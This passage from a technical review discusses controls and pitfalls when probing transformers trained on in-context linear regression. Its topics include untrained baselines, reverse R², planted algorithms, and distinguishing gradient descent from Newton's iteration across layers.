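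A stricter control uses a target that depends on the prompt but would not help the network predict, such as a moment vector with each label multiplied by the wrong input. In the earlier two-example prompt, this gives 1·(0, 1) + (−1)·(1, 1) = (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0). If a hidden state holds only w or the true moment vector, a linear probe scores 0 on the mismatched one. A nonlinear probe that multiplies inputs and labels itself could recover both. A large gap between the scores on the true and mismatched vectors is evidence that the network at least matched labels with inputs, though it may have done nothing more.

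Prompt length also needs to be controlled for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so the paper shuffles labels only among states at the same position. In regression, the diagonal entries of XᵀX grow with the number of examples. If half the prompts have 8 examples and half have 40, a probe that uses only prompt length reaches an R² of 0.84 for such an entry. Shuffling labels within each length exposes this because it preserves the relationship between length and label, which shuffling across lengths removes.

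### Why untrained networks can pass

Researchers can also probe a network of the same shape with random parameters. Hewitt and Liang tried this with an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe on it identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely test their findings against randomized networks. *Inside the Loop* (2026) used an untrained transformer as its control.

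Kutluozen and colleagues explain why a random network can do so well. Let each feature of the network be a function of the input x with random parameters ω. If the target z is smooth enough, it equals an average over all possible ω:

z(x) = average of β(ω) × feature(x; ω),

for some function β. A network with H random features contains a sample from this average. A linear probe can give each sampled feature the weight β(ω)/H, and its squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/H. For k targets, the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

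H ≥ kK²B²/(εδ),

where K limits the size of the features and B measures how complicated the targets are. A wide enough random network will therefore pass, although "wide enough" can be impractically large when B is large.

The researchers tested the argument in the simulation mentioned earlier. They drew two hidden variables uniformly between −1 and 1, passed them through a fixed set of 256 random cosine functions, and fed the results to a two-layer network whose width ranged from 4 to 1,024. At a width of about 100, an untrained network reached a forward R² (the usual probe score) close to 1. Networks trained to output the variables also scored about 1, so the forward score could not distinguish trained from untrained networks beyond very small widths.

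### Reverse predictivity and its ceiling

The two kinds of network differed much more when Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a reverse probe, which predicts the hidden state f from the target z. They call its score reverse predictivity:

reverse R² = 1 − (mean of |f − Wz − b|²) / (mean of |f − average of f|²),

where the matrix W and vector b minimize the error. It is the share of the hidden state's variance that is a linear function of the target. At a width of 1,024, it was only about 0.2 for the random network, against the 0.99 and 0.78 reported earlier for networks trained with and without weight decay.

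The theory predicts that the random network's value will fall towards 0 as the unrelated part of its features grows, but it levelled off near 0.2. The researchers say this is because finite networks don't meet the theory's assumptions exactly. The input may also contribute, since the two variables linearly explain 25% of the variance of the 256 cosines before the network processes them.

A small target cannot fill a large hidden state, so reverse R² has a ceiling. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_H be the variances of the hidden state along its principal directions, and r the number of linearly independent coordinates in the target. Then

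reverse R² ≤ (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_H).

Suppose a 512-number hidden state holds a 20-dimensional w along 20 directions with variance 1. If the other 492 directions have variance 0.5, reverse R² is 20/266 = 0.075, which equals the ceiling. If they have variance 2, reverse R² is 0.02 and the ceiling is 0.04. Forward R² is 1 in both cases.

A low reverse R² shows that the target linearly explains little of the hidden state's variance. The network may still use the target, because a regression transformer must also represent inputs, labels and positions, and because a target encoded along a curve would also score low. A high reverse R² rules out the case where the target is a minor by-product of many random features, but it doesn't show that the hidden state encodes the target rather than a correlated quantity. For example, a hidden state that holds only the moment vector has a reverse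 R² of 0.82 for w after 40 examples in 8 dimensions, the same as its forward R².

Results on image models show that reverse R² can mislead when comparing trained and untrained models. On drawings of people and animals, the trained model DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.18 for their positions, against 0.02 for an untrained copy. In one of the two drawing styles, reverse R² was 35% of its ceiling for the trained model and 5% for the untrained one. But on two standard image datasets, the trained models had a lower reverse R² than untrained ones, even though the variables could be decoded from them more accurately. The untrained models' activations varied along only a few directions on those datasets, which made a high reverse R² easier to reach.

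Kutluozen and colleagues propose two further diagnostics. The first, spectral concentration, rescales the r leading directions of the hidden state to equal variance and measures how much of them the target explains. In the simulation, it was close to 1 for trained networks, but for random ones it rose from 0.31 at width 64 to 0.71 at width 1,024, so it distinguishes trained from random networks less well when they are wide. The second tests a probe on data unlike the data used to fit it. When the drawing style changed, the average correlation between decoded and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy.

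One control would be to fit the probe on ordinary prompts, freeze it, and test it on prompts whose inputs have twice the variance. A probe that decodes w would still score 1. A probe that decodes the moment vector would fall from 0.82 to 0 (for 8 coordinates and 40 examples), because the moment vector doubles while w stays the same. The comparison is fair only if the network still predicts accurately on the new prompts.

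### Random features on regression prompts

No published study appears to have probed an untrained transformer on in-context linear regression. The random-feature argument is probably much weaker for that task than for the simulation. A prompt with 40 examples in 20 dimensions contains 840 numbers, compared with two in the simulation, and these have 353,220 pairwise products, including squares. If a hidden state held 512 random weighted sums of these products, with all the weights drawn from the same normal distribution, a linear probe would recover only about 2% of the variance in the moment vector.

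Attention makes the task easier because it adds up contributions from many positions. At the start of training, attention scores are usually close to zero, so each position averages everything before it almost evenly. In an idealized transformer with exactly even averages and no layer normalization, a label position holds its own label, the average input and the average label after one layer. The two averages amount to a single example, so no probe can explain more than 1/d of the variance in w.

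A second layer can do better. The random feed-forward network in the first layer can multiply each label by the average of the inputs so far, and the second layer can average these products. Each product contains the correct pair yᵢxᵢ, diluted by mismatched pairs. If the first layer supplied the products perfectly and the network weighted the positions in the best possible way, a linear probe for w would have an R² of

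q/(1 + q), where q = 1/(d + 1) + 1/(2d + 1) + … + 1/(nd + 1).

After 40 examples, the score for an untrained network is 0.17 with 20 coordinates and 0.50 with four. The true moment vector would give 0.66 and 0.89. These are rough figures for two idealized layers, and a deeper random network might do better. The missing baseline matters because an untrained network could in principle score 0.5 on the four-coordinate problems that Akyürek and colleagues probed.

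The inverse of XᵀX should be harder for a random network to approximate than the moment vector. When n is close to d, XᵀX is often nearly singular, and its inverse is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. That makes B large, and the necessary width grows with B². Comparing trained and untrained networks should therefore be more informative at n = d than at n = 40.

The closest published result supports the view that width is a constraint. *Asymptotic Study of In-context Learning with Random Transformers through Equivalent Models* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) freezes a random feed-forward layer and trains only the output weights, which amounts to fitting a linear probe for the query's label. The random layer does not have to combine examples, because attention has already computed the moment vector and multiplied it by the query. Even so, the paper's theory has the layer's width grow in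 proportion to d², and its simulations with 80 coordinates use widths of around 6,400.

Other work on random transformers does not fill the gap, because it trains or designs the network's input. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a random attention layer can average labels according to how close their inputs are to the query. But the proof uses prompt vectors calculated for each function and each set of random parameters, so the result does not apply to ordinary lists of examples. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), random transformers learned arithmetic and parenthesis balancing when only their embeddings were trained, so an untrained control for regression should have random embeddings too.

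### Networks that recognize the weight vector

An untrained network can't rule out memorization during training. Suppose a transformer sees only M different weight vectors t₁, …, t_M in training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, give the best estimate for such a network:

estimate = p₁t₁ + … + p_M t_M,

where pₘ is proportional to exp(−Eₘ/2σ²), Eₘ is the squared error of tₘ on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The probabilities pₘ add up to 1. The network compares the examples with a memorized list and never has to solve a regression.

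A network trained only on the weight vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 2), with σ² = 0.125, the value Carroll and colleagues used, infers the correct vector from the two-example prompt. The first example, (1, 1) with label 1, fits both vectors, but the second, (0, 1) with label −1, fits only (2, −1). If the hidden vector is instead (1, 0), which was not in the training set, the labels become 1 and 0, and least squares gives (1, 0). The squared errors of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) are then 1 and 4, so the network wrongly puts almost all its probability on (2, −1).

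If a transformer is trained on prompts generated from only M weight vectors, t₁, …, t_M, a linear probe can score almost perfectly on test prompts that use the same vectors. The hidden state only has to encode the probability of each vector, because the probe can store the vectors themselves in its own matrix. Holding out prompts does not help when the held-out prompts reuse these vectors. The test needs weight vectors that were not used to train either the probe or the transformer.

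Hewitt and Liang's control task is useful again because the M weight vectors repeat across prompts, as words repeat across sentences. A researcher can assign each weight vector an unrelated random vector and train the probe to predict that instead of w. If the hidden state identifies each task separately, the probe will succeed. If it holds only an accurate estimate of w, a linear probe can explain only about d/M of the variance, or 1.6% when w has d = 8 coordinates and M = 512.

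Transformers do learn to recognize tasks in this way. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained them on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Moving an internal vector from one sequence to another made the network's predictions follow the first sequence's process. In regression, Carroll and colleagues found that the result depends on when training stops. They varied M from 1 to 32,768, with 8 coordinates and up to 16 examples. At intermediate values of M, the transformers first came close to ridge regression and later specialized in the memorized vectors, so their error on new weight vectors fell and then rose. Probes fitted at two points in the same training run could therefore be detecting different algorithms.

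The network of Garg and colleagues avoids this problem because it received new weight vectors throughout training. The fixed-weight control network from 2022, with M = 1, is the extreme case. When M is finite, a researcher should first check whether the network predicts accurately on new weight vectors. If it does but the probe fails, the probe may need refitting on new vectors, because *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that networks can represent known and new tasks in nearly separate subspaces.

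### Planted algorithms

The controls so far guard against false positives. Researchers can check for false negatives by testing the probe on a network built to contain the quantity being probed for.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable construction, designed for prompts in which w changes partway through, but does not probe it. Each example's token contains the products of its input with itself and with its label. One attention head averages these products over the examples so far, and a feed-forward network multiplies the averages by the number of examples. The hidden state then holds XᵀX and the moment vector. On prompts with a single w, a linear probe of this hidden state should have an R² of about 1 for both. It should reach only 0.82 for the least-squares weights after 40 examples in 8 dimensions, because the network has not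 yet inverted XᵀX. A much higher score for the weights would point to a mistake in the probing code.

Hand-built networks are easier to probe than trained ones because they store each quantity cleanly. A harder test is to add a known vector to the hidden states of a trained network and reduce the vector's variance until the probe can no longer recover it. If a quantity sits alone in a direction with variance 0.01 and the ridge penalty λ/N is 1, the probe's R² is only 0.02, even though the hidden state contains a perfect copy. Without this test, a researcher might conclude that the network doesn't hold the quantity.

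Planted algorithms show what a probing method can detect and which algorithms it can tell apart. They don't show that a trained network runs the planted algorithm, even if the two get the same scores.

### Checklist

| Control | Result to expect | If the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw prompt | R² of 0 for w, the least-squares weights and the moment vector | The inputs are not symmetric around zero, or the code has an error |
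| Nonlinear probe on the raw prompt | Far below its score on hidden states | The probe can do the regression itself; use a simpler one |
| Targets shuffled among prompts of the same length | About 0 on new prompts | The probe is overfitting, or the test data are not independent |
| Labels multiplied by the wrong inputs | Far below the score for the real moment vector | The probe may be doing the multiplication |
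| Several untrained networks, each with its own best penalty | Clearly below the trained network, especially at n = d | Random mixing could explain the score |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | Higher than in untrained networks | The target takes up little variance or has a curved encoding; the network may still use it |
| Frozen probe on inputs with a new variance | Little change, if predictions stay accurate | The probe may be reading the moment vector |
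| Weight vectors absent from training | Accurate predictions and a similar R² | If both fail, suspect memorization; if only the probe fails, refit it on new vectors |
| Network with a planted algorithm | About 1 for quantities stored linearly, and the calculated lower score for others | The probe or its penalty is unsuitable, so its failure on a trained network means little |

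## Following quantities through the layers to identify the algorithm

A probe that passes the controls in the checklist shows that training made a quantity readable. To get from there to an algorithm, researchers usually argue as follows:

1. The algorithm computes a certain quantity.
2. A probe decodes that quantity from the network.
3. The network therefore runs the algorithm.

Decoding a quantity that an algorithm computes doesn't show that the network runs that algorithm, because another algorithm may compute the same quantity. The inference holds only if nothing else the network could plausibly be doing would make the quantity decodable. This condition fails for the least-squares weights, since gradient descent, Newton's iteration and the Sherman–Morrison formula all produce them or something very close. It is more plausible for a quantity that only one of these methods requires, but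 researchers can rule out only the alternatives they have thought of.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, describe a case where the argument fails. They trained ten-layer transformers to read a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and to output that digit of N in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The textbook formula divides N by B^D, rounds down and takes the result modulo B. Linear probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 at the earliest layer, the quotient with 0.96 at layer 2 and the answer with 0.94 at the last layer. The quantities therefore peaked in the order the formula needs them. The raw values of N, B and D explained at most half the variance of any of these three quantities.

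A probe could decode the quotient at the position of D. To test whether the output positions used it, Darade and Thorat replaced what those positions read from there with what they would have read in another prompt. If they were reading the quotient, the answer should have changed whenever the other prompt had a different N or B, but it never did. When only D differed, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore getting D from that position and nothing usable about N or B. The network might still divide somewhere else, but a search for a small set of connections that preserved most of the accuracy found largely separate routes for N, B and D, which met only at the output.

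Much of the quotient was already decodable from untrained copies of these networks. Training closed the largest share of the gap between their score and 1 at layer 6, where it closed 33%, but the score itself peaked at layer 2. The layer where a quantity is easiest to decode can therefore differ from the layer where the trained network did most to compute it.

Other studies have run into similar problems. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a high R² but a failed intervention in the language model OLMo-2-1B, on sequences from hidden Markov models. Kantamneni and colleagues could decode quantities used by three different methods from transformers trained on oscillators. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. It found that several algorithms could be causally aligned with the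 same network, so even interventions may not narrow the candidates to one.

### Newton's iteration passes through gradient-descent iterates

Following a quantity through the layers should help distinguish two algorithms that reach the same answer through different intermediate values. However, with one natural starting point, gradient descent and Newton's iteration follow the same path to the answer.

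Write C for XᵀX/n and b for Xᵀy/n, so that the least-squares weights solve Cw = b. Gradient descent from zero with step size η leaves an error of

w − wⱼ = (I − ηC)ʲ w

after j steps. Now start Newton's iteration, with C in place of XᵀX, from M₀ = ηI. Each step squares the remaining error, as before, so after s steps

I − MₛC = (I − ηC) raised to the power 2ˢ.

Newton's estimate Mₛb therefore equals the gradient-descent iterate after 2ˢ steps. *Systematic Review of Newton-Schulz Iterations with Unified Factorizations* (Stotsky, 2022) gives both error formulas. If the slower method in that review, the Durand iteration, starts from ηI, multiplying the matrix it produces at each step by b gives the gradient-descent iterates.

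The reason is that both methods add up the same series,

C⁻¹ = η(I + (I − ηC) + (I − ηC)² + …).

Each step of gradient descent adds one term to a power series, while each step of Newton's iteration doubles the number of terms. *Convergence Rate Improvement of Richardson and Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2020) likewise derives Newton's steps as a fast expansion of a power series.

Suppose C has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 along the two coordinate axes, w = (1, 1) and η = 2/3. Both methods get the first coordinate right immediately, because 1 − ηλ is 0 for its eigenvalue λ = 1.5. For the second coordinate, 1 − ηλ is 2/3, and the estimate after j gradient steps is 1 − (2/3)ʲ. The first four gradient descent estimates are therefore 0.333, 0.556, 0.704 and 0.802, while Newton's iteration skips 0.704 and reaches 0.802 on its third estimate.

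| Gradient-descent step | Newton step | Second coordinate | R² for the least-squares weights from this iterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.92 |
| 3 | none | 0.704 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.802 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.961 | 0.9996 |

The last column assumes very long prompts in which a coin flip decides which coordinate has the larger eigenvalue. Without the coin flip, every iterate would be a fixed linear function of w, so a probe would score 1 on every one.

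We cannot tell from a single hidden state containing (1, 0.802) which of the two methods the network used, because both can produce that vector. Only the rate at which the second component grows across layers distinguishes them. If its values in successive layers are 0.556, 0.704 and 0.802, the network is adding one term per layer. If they are 0.556, 0.802 and 0.961, it is doubling the number of terms with each layer.

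### Measuring the pace

R² measures that pace poorly because neighbouring iterates are so similar. In the coin-flip example, a probe could predict the fourth gradient-descent iterate with an R² of 0.996 from a hidden state that held only the third. A researcher who picked the best-scoring iterate at each layer would need scores accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

The decoded weights are more informative than the score. Because of the coin flip, a probe for w can rescale the whole iterate but can't correct the slow coordinate separately. If the true weights are (1, 1), the ratio of the slow decoded coordinate to the fast one is still 0.333, 0.556, 0.704 or 0.802. This works only if the hidden state holds a single iterate. If it also holds the moment vector, the probe can combine the two, as in the earlier example with two variances.

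The pace also depends on how much a single layer can compute. Stotsky points out that three ordinary Newton steps equal one step of an eighth-order version, which multiplies the number of terms by eight. Fu and colleagues match each middle layer with about three Newton steps, but that number depends on which version of the method they chose as the unit, so the growth in the number of terms is the more basic finding.

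Gradient descent can also be fast if its step size can change. In the example above, a first step of 2/3 followed by a step of 2 gives exactly (1, 1), which Newton's iteration only approaches. A trained network could store these two step sizes in its parameters and use them whichever way the coin lands, because both orders have the same two eigenvalues. Drawing the eigenvalues from a continuous distribution rules out this shortcut too. Fast convergence on such prompts is good evidence against gradient descent with a fixed step size and one step per layer. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method, since methods with momentum or well-chosen step sizes are also faster than plain gradient descent.

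The exact match between the methods also depends on where Newton's iteration starts. The version described earlier starts from a multiple of XᵀX, not of the identity. With M₀ = αC and α = 4/9, the first coordinate is again correct immediately, but the second takes the values 0.111, 0.210, 0.376, none of which are in the gradient-descent sequence. They are iterates of gradient descent on a different objective, the squared length of Cw − b. A probe could in principle use this difference to tell the methods apart, but it is easy to miss because the first ordinary gradient-descent iterate would predict the 0.210 iterate with an R² of 0.987.

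Some candidate algorithms are even more alike. When both start from zero, plain gradient descent and the normalized version that Zhang and Cao found produce first iterates that point in the same direction and differ only in length.

### Labels and transformed inputs in sequence models

The 2023 mesa-optimization paper by von Oswald and colleagues follows two quantities through the layers at once. Its task resembles in-context linear regression. Each sequence has its own random orthogonal matrix, which maps each item to the next, with some noise added. Each item is therefore the label for the one before it, and the network has to infer a weight matrix instead of a weight vector.

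The researchers probed for the next item, which is the label, and for the current item multiplied by a regularized inverse,

(SₜSₜᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ × current item,

where the columns of Sₜ are the earlier items and 1/λ sets the strength of the regularization. They fitted a separate linear probe for each layer and each context length. The target was not the exact inverse but an approximation from six steps of the Chebyshev method, an iterative solver with momentum. A probe could therefore score perfectly on a network that had not finished inverting the matrix.

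These targets separate two ways of using the layers. A network that takes one plain gradient step per layer should improve its estimate of the label at every layer and leave the inputs unchanged. In the paper's deeper construction, the layers gradually transform the inputs, and a single gradient step at the end produces the prediction. In a six-layer network with linear attention, both probes improved with depth and with context length. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a "hybrid algorithm" that improves the prediction and the inputs together. They found the same pattern in standard transformers with softmax attention.

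The label probe is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. The networks' predictions are the first few entries of the last hidden state, so a linear probe there must do about as well as the network itself. The improvement over earlier layers does reflect computation in the layers, since the current item alone can't be used to predict the next one when the matrix is random. But any method that refines its answer gradually would show the same improvement.

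The transformed inputs are a more specific target, but a high probe score for them should be compared with a baseline. In the coin-flip example, with very long prompts and no regularization, the raw input alone explains 75% of the variance of C⁻¹x. The sum of two terms of the series explains 92%, and the sum of four terms explains 99%. Newton's iteration passes through the same values. A probe score that improves across layers fits both the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, which adds terms one layer at a time, and the construction by Fu and colleagues, which also transforms the inputs. Only the pace of improvement would distinguish the two.

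Another part of the paper does address the pace, although it uses predictions instead of probes. As context length grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly as those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm did. The agreement is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy, not to match the transformers.

They also directly tested a rival explanation, that the transformer finds earlier items similar to the current one and averages what came after them, without fitting a linear model. This method relies on the nonlinearity of softmax to pick out the closest matches. But when the researchers replaced a single softmax layer with a linear one trained to reproduce its outputs, the network performed almost as well, provided that the items had enough coordinates and the replaced layer was not the first. The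 matching method also gets much worse as the number of coordinates grows, while least squares hardly does. Together, these results make it unlikely that the transformer uses the matching method.

The first layer behaved differently because it pairs each item with the one before it, as the regression requires. From its output at item 50, a linear probe recovered item 49 almost perfectly, and the error rose quickly for earlier items. On a harder task, where each observation showed only part of the underlying state and good predictions required a longer history, the probe could recover items 46 to 49. This selectivity is better evidence than a single high score, since we would not expect a layer that mixed all the earlier items together to favour the ones the algorithm uses.

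A network can also run the expected algorithm and still fail a probe for the label. When the first item has a standard normal distribution, the single gradient step that Zheng and colleagues' network learns does not recover the correct next item. The label probe tests whether the algorithm works, not whether the network runs it.

### A learned representation, then a regression

In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, each label is a linear function of Φ(x) plus a little noise, where Φ is the fixed transformation mentioned earlier, a small neural network. The best method has two stages, computing Φ(x) for every example and then running ridge regression on the results.

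The researchers probed all 12 layers of their transformers for Φ(x) and for the optimal ridge regression's prediction. The error for Φ(x) fell through the lower layers and rose in the upper ones, while the error for the ridge prediction fell steadily. When Φ had more layers, the transformer needed more layers to compute it. In the clearest case, where Φ had four layers, its output was readable at the input positions by the transformer's layer 5 and at the label positions by layer 6, and the ridge prediction started to improve from layer 7.

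The error for Φ(x) rises just as the regression begins. This suggests that the network uses the representation, since it could overwrite Φ(x) after using it. If the representation were only a by-product of mixing, there would be no obvious reason for it to fade at that point.

The study's baseline, a probe on the current raw input, is a more useful comparison for Φ(x) than for the inferred weights. If Φ is a single layer of the type used in the study, a linear function of the raw input explains 74% of the variance in its output, before the final rescaling to unit length. Only a probe's improvement over this baseline is evidence that the transformer has computed Φ(x). The baseline explains almost none of the variance in the ridge prediction, because that prediction depends on the inferred weights.

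The ridge prediction is a weak probing target for the same reason as the label in the mesa-optimization paper. The trained transformers predicted almost as well as the optimal ridge regression, and their output layer is linear, so a linear probe on the last hidden state was bound to find the ridge prediction. The probe's error falls steadily over the earlier layers, which shows where the prediction forms, but gradient descent, Newton's iteration and a direct formula spread over several layers could all produce that fall.

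To test whether the upper layers really contain the regression, the researchers transplanted them. They took layers 5 to 12 from a transformer trained with a three-layer Φ, froze them, and gave them ordinary linear regression problems in 20 coordinates, with no Φ. The frozen layers expect hidden states in the format of layer 4, so the researchers trained a new input stage to supply it. They tried three versions:

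| New input stage | Result with the frozen upper layers |
|---|---|
| Linear map of each input or label | Reasonable but not optimal |
| Linear map, with each input also copied to its label's position | Slightly better |
| One transformer layer | Nearly optimal |

The new transformer layer might have been doing the regression itself, so the researchers also trained a one-layer transformer alone on the same problems. Its error was about 1.01, roughly that of a predictor that ignores the examples. They attribute this to the prompt format, which puts inputs and labels at separate positions, so a single attention layer can't easily form the products yᵢxᵢ that even one gradient step requires.

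The transplant is stronger evidence than the probes because it shows what the upper layers can do on inputs that never went through Φ. Training did adapt the input stage to those layers, and a layer that is useless alone may contribute more in combination, for example by matching labels with inputs. But the linear versions of the input stage could not combine examples at all, and the predictions were still reasonable, so the frozen layers must perform much of the regression. The experiment does not identify which regression algorithm they use.

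The study also probed the network on sequences in which each item depends on the previous three through a fixed Φ. The network copied the most recent earlier representation to the current position, as the researchers' construction requires. The probes could not decode any representations from further back, which the construction doesn't need there.

### Fitting internal outputs to the terms of a formula

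With one coordinate, the least-squares solution is short enough to check term by term. For a line with an intercept, the prediction at a query u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is now the variance of the inputs and C their covariance with the labels. Two studies from 2026 reverse the usual direction of a probe. Instead of predicting a target from hidden states, they use linear regression to predict the network's internal outputs from candidate terms such as C/V.

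Both studies use the same tiny transformer, with two layers, linear attention and hidden states of four numbers, and train it to output the least-squares prediction from 50 noisy examples. The network has to divide by V. Layer normalization can do this because it divides each attention output by the standard deviation of its entries, which is proportional to V in the hand-built construction. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, trained ten such networks and chose one in which the reciprocal of that standard deviation correlated with 1/V at 0.91. A single entry of its last hidden state dominated the output. Regressing that entry on ȳ, u − x̄ and (C/V)(u − x̄) gave a fit with a correlation of 0.995. The entry itself correlated with the least-squares prediction at −0.994, and the output layer can reverse the sign.

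These correlations are less decisive than they seem because V varies little in this experiment. With 50 standard normal inputs, its standard deviation is about a fifth of its mean. A network that multiplied C by the best constant instead of dividing it by V would still make predictions that have a correlation of 0.990 with least squares. The observed correlation of 0.994 is only slightly higher. The regression did not include C(u − x̄) as a competing term, so the fit for that entry is weak evidence of division. The network as a whole must correct for V somehow, since its squared error is 0.0007 and would be roughly 0.04 without any correction.

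The follow-up, Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, hides the query from the averages and reaches a lower error. It splits the output into a part from the query position and a part from the 50 example positions, and fits both with nine terms and a constant. The most important coefficients are:

| Term | Query position | Example positions | Whole output |
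|---|---|---|---|
| ȳ | 0.046 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| ȳ/V | 0.722 | −0.720 | 0.000 |
| (C/V)u | 1.003 | −0.003 | 1.000 |
| (C/V)x̄ | −0.243 | −0.758 | −1.003 |
| R² of the fit | 0.9977 | 0.957 | 0.99997 |

The coefficients for the whole output match the formula almost perfectly. Those for the two parts are harder to interpret, because ȳ and ȳ/V have a correlation of 0.98. For the example positions, the coefficient of ȳ is 0.951, but 1/V averages about 1.06 here, so the −0.720 for ȳ/V cancels most of it and leaves about 0.18. By the same calculation, the query position supplies about 0.81. Although the regression describes the sum well, Hagiwara reads the 0.951 alone and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the example positions supply almost all of ȳ. Hagiwara also chose the terms partly to improve the fit for the example positions, which makes the 0.957 less impressive.

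Correlated terms also make it harder to tell which algorithm the network uses. Hagiwara compared the trained network with gradient descent on the slope. With the best of five step sizes, four steps gave a squared error of 0.000061, compared with 0.000058 for the network. The least-squares predictions have a variance of about 2, so the output of those four steps would also fit the closed formula with an R² of about 0.99997. The network's nearly perfect fit to the formula therefore can't show whether it divides by V or takes four gradient steps.

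Hagiwara prefers the division because the network is small. A construction in the July study needs three layers for two gradient steps, so two layers seem too few for four steps. This is a sensible way to support the missing premise, because a small enough network can't implement some rival algorithms. It is not a proof, since a trained network may need fewer layers than a hand-built one.

The other training runs suggest that networks of this size can be accurate without dividing through the second layer's normalization. If they all had to divide this way, the normalization's standard deviation should correlate strongly with V in every accurate network. In the July study, the correlation was only 0.51 in the most accurate of the ten networks, and Hagiwara infers that another kind of solution exists. In the follow-up, it was 0.97 in the most accurate network but 0.46 and 0.35 in the next two.

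## Comparing the decoded weights with the weights implied by the predictions

Researchers score a probe for the least-squares weights by how closely its output matches those weights, so the score doesn't use the network's own predictions. To test whether the decoded weights describe what the network does, researchers have to compare them with the induced weights, the vector that best reproduces the network's predictions. This comparison is most useful on prompts where the network's predictions differ slightly from those of least squares.

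### Computing the induced weights

To compute the induced weights for one set of examples, Fu and colleagues use many more queries than there are coordinates. Stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q and the network's predictions in a column p. Then

induced weights = (QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀp.

This is the least-squares formula again, with the network's answers in place of the true labels.

In the earlier two-example prompt, the least-squares weights are (2, −1). Suppose a network predicts 1.8 for the query (1, 0), −0.8 for (0, 1) and 1.3 for (1, 1). QᵀQ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and Qᵀp is (3.1, 0.5), so the induced weights are (1.9, −0.7).

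Akyürek and colleagues define the distance between two learners as the squared distance between their induced weights, averaged over prompts and sets of queries. If a textbook method already has a weight vector, they use that vector. For the network above, the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 from least squares and 1.3² + 0.5² = 1.94 from ridge regression with λ = 1, whose weights are (0.6, −0.2).

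Fu and colleagues instead use cosine similarity, which compares only directions. Using it here reverses the ranking. The similarity is 0.9995 with ridge regression and 0.994 with least squares, even though the ridge weights are less than a third as long as the network's. They report that distances led to the same observations in their experiments, but anyone trying to tell ridge regression from least squares should also compare lengths.

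### What a single vector leaves out

The three predictions above are not quite linear in the query. The induced weights give 1.9, −0.7 and 1.2, each 0.1 away from the corresponding prediction. The induced weights also depend on which queries are used, and using only (1, 0) and (1, 1) would give (1.8, −0.5).

With many standard normal queries, the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of a linear method splits into two parts:

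prediction difference = |induced weights − method's weights|² + nonlinear part.

The nonlinear part is the mean squared error that remains after the linear fit. The cross term is zero because the residuals of the fit are uncorrelated with the queries.

This limits how nonlinear the network of Akyürek and colleagues can be. With eight coordinates, the difference between its predictions and those of least squares, divided by the number of coordinates, was almost always below 0.01. The undivided difference was therefore almost always below 0.08, and the nonlinear part cannot be larger than that difference. After n examples, for n up to 8, the least-squares predictions have a variance of n, so nonlinearity could account for at most about 8% of the variance after one example and 2% after four.

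The transformer's predictions were nonlinear in the query when there were fewer examples than coordinates, and this nonlinearity faded gradually as the number of examples grew. The nonlinearity is unlikely to improve the predictions, because the best possible prediction on this task is linear in the query.

The hidden state at yₙ cannot depend on the query that follows, so the weights decoded there are the same for every query. They can't account for the part of the prediction that is nonlinear in the query, which the network must add when it processes the query. At the query's own position, the decoded vector could change with the query. A researcher can test this by fixing the examples, changing the query and measuring how much the decoded vector changes.

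### Predictions from every layer

A trained network makes its predictions only at the last layer. To get predictions from earlier layers, Fu and colleagues froze a 12-layer transformer and trained a new linear readout on each layer to predict the true label. Each readout is a linear probe for a single number, and its predictions have induced weights, as any other learner's do.

They then compared each layer with the iterates of several solvers, using prompts with 20 coordinates and up to 40 examples. One measure was the cosine similarity of the induced weights. The other was the cosine similarity of the errors: list the 40 prediction errors that each method makes on a prompt, and compare the two lists. The highest similarities they found at the first and last layers were:

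| Solver | Errors, layer 1 | Induced weights, layer 1 | Errors, layer 12 | Induced weights, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's iteration | 0.920 | 0.007 | 0.994 | 0.974 |
| Gradient descent | 0.954 | 0.069 | 0.987 | 0.978 |

At layer 1, the errors agree well although the induced weights have almost nothing in common. This is probably because both methods' predictions are still close to zero, which makes both errors close to minus the label.

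At layer 12, the transformer's errors agree slightly better with Newton's iteration, while its induced weights agree slightly better with gradient descent, so agreement at the final layer does not distinguish the two solvers. Fu and colleagues distinguish them by how quickly the transformer progresses across layers.

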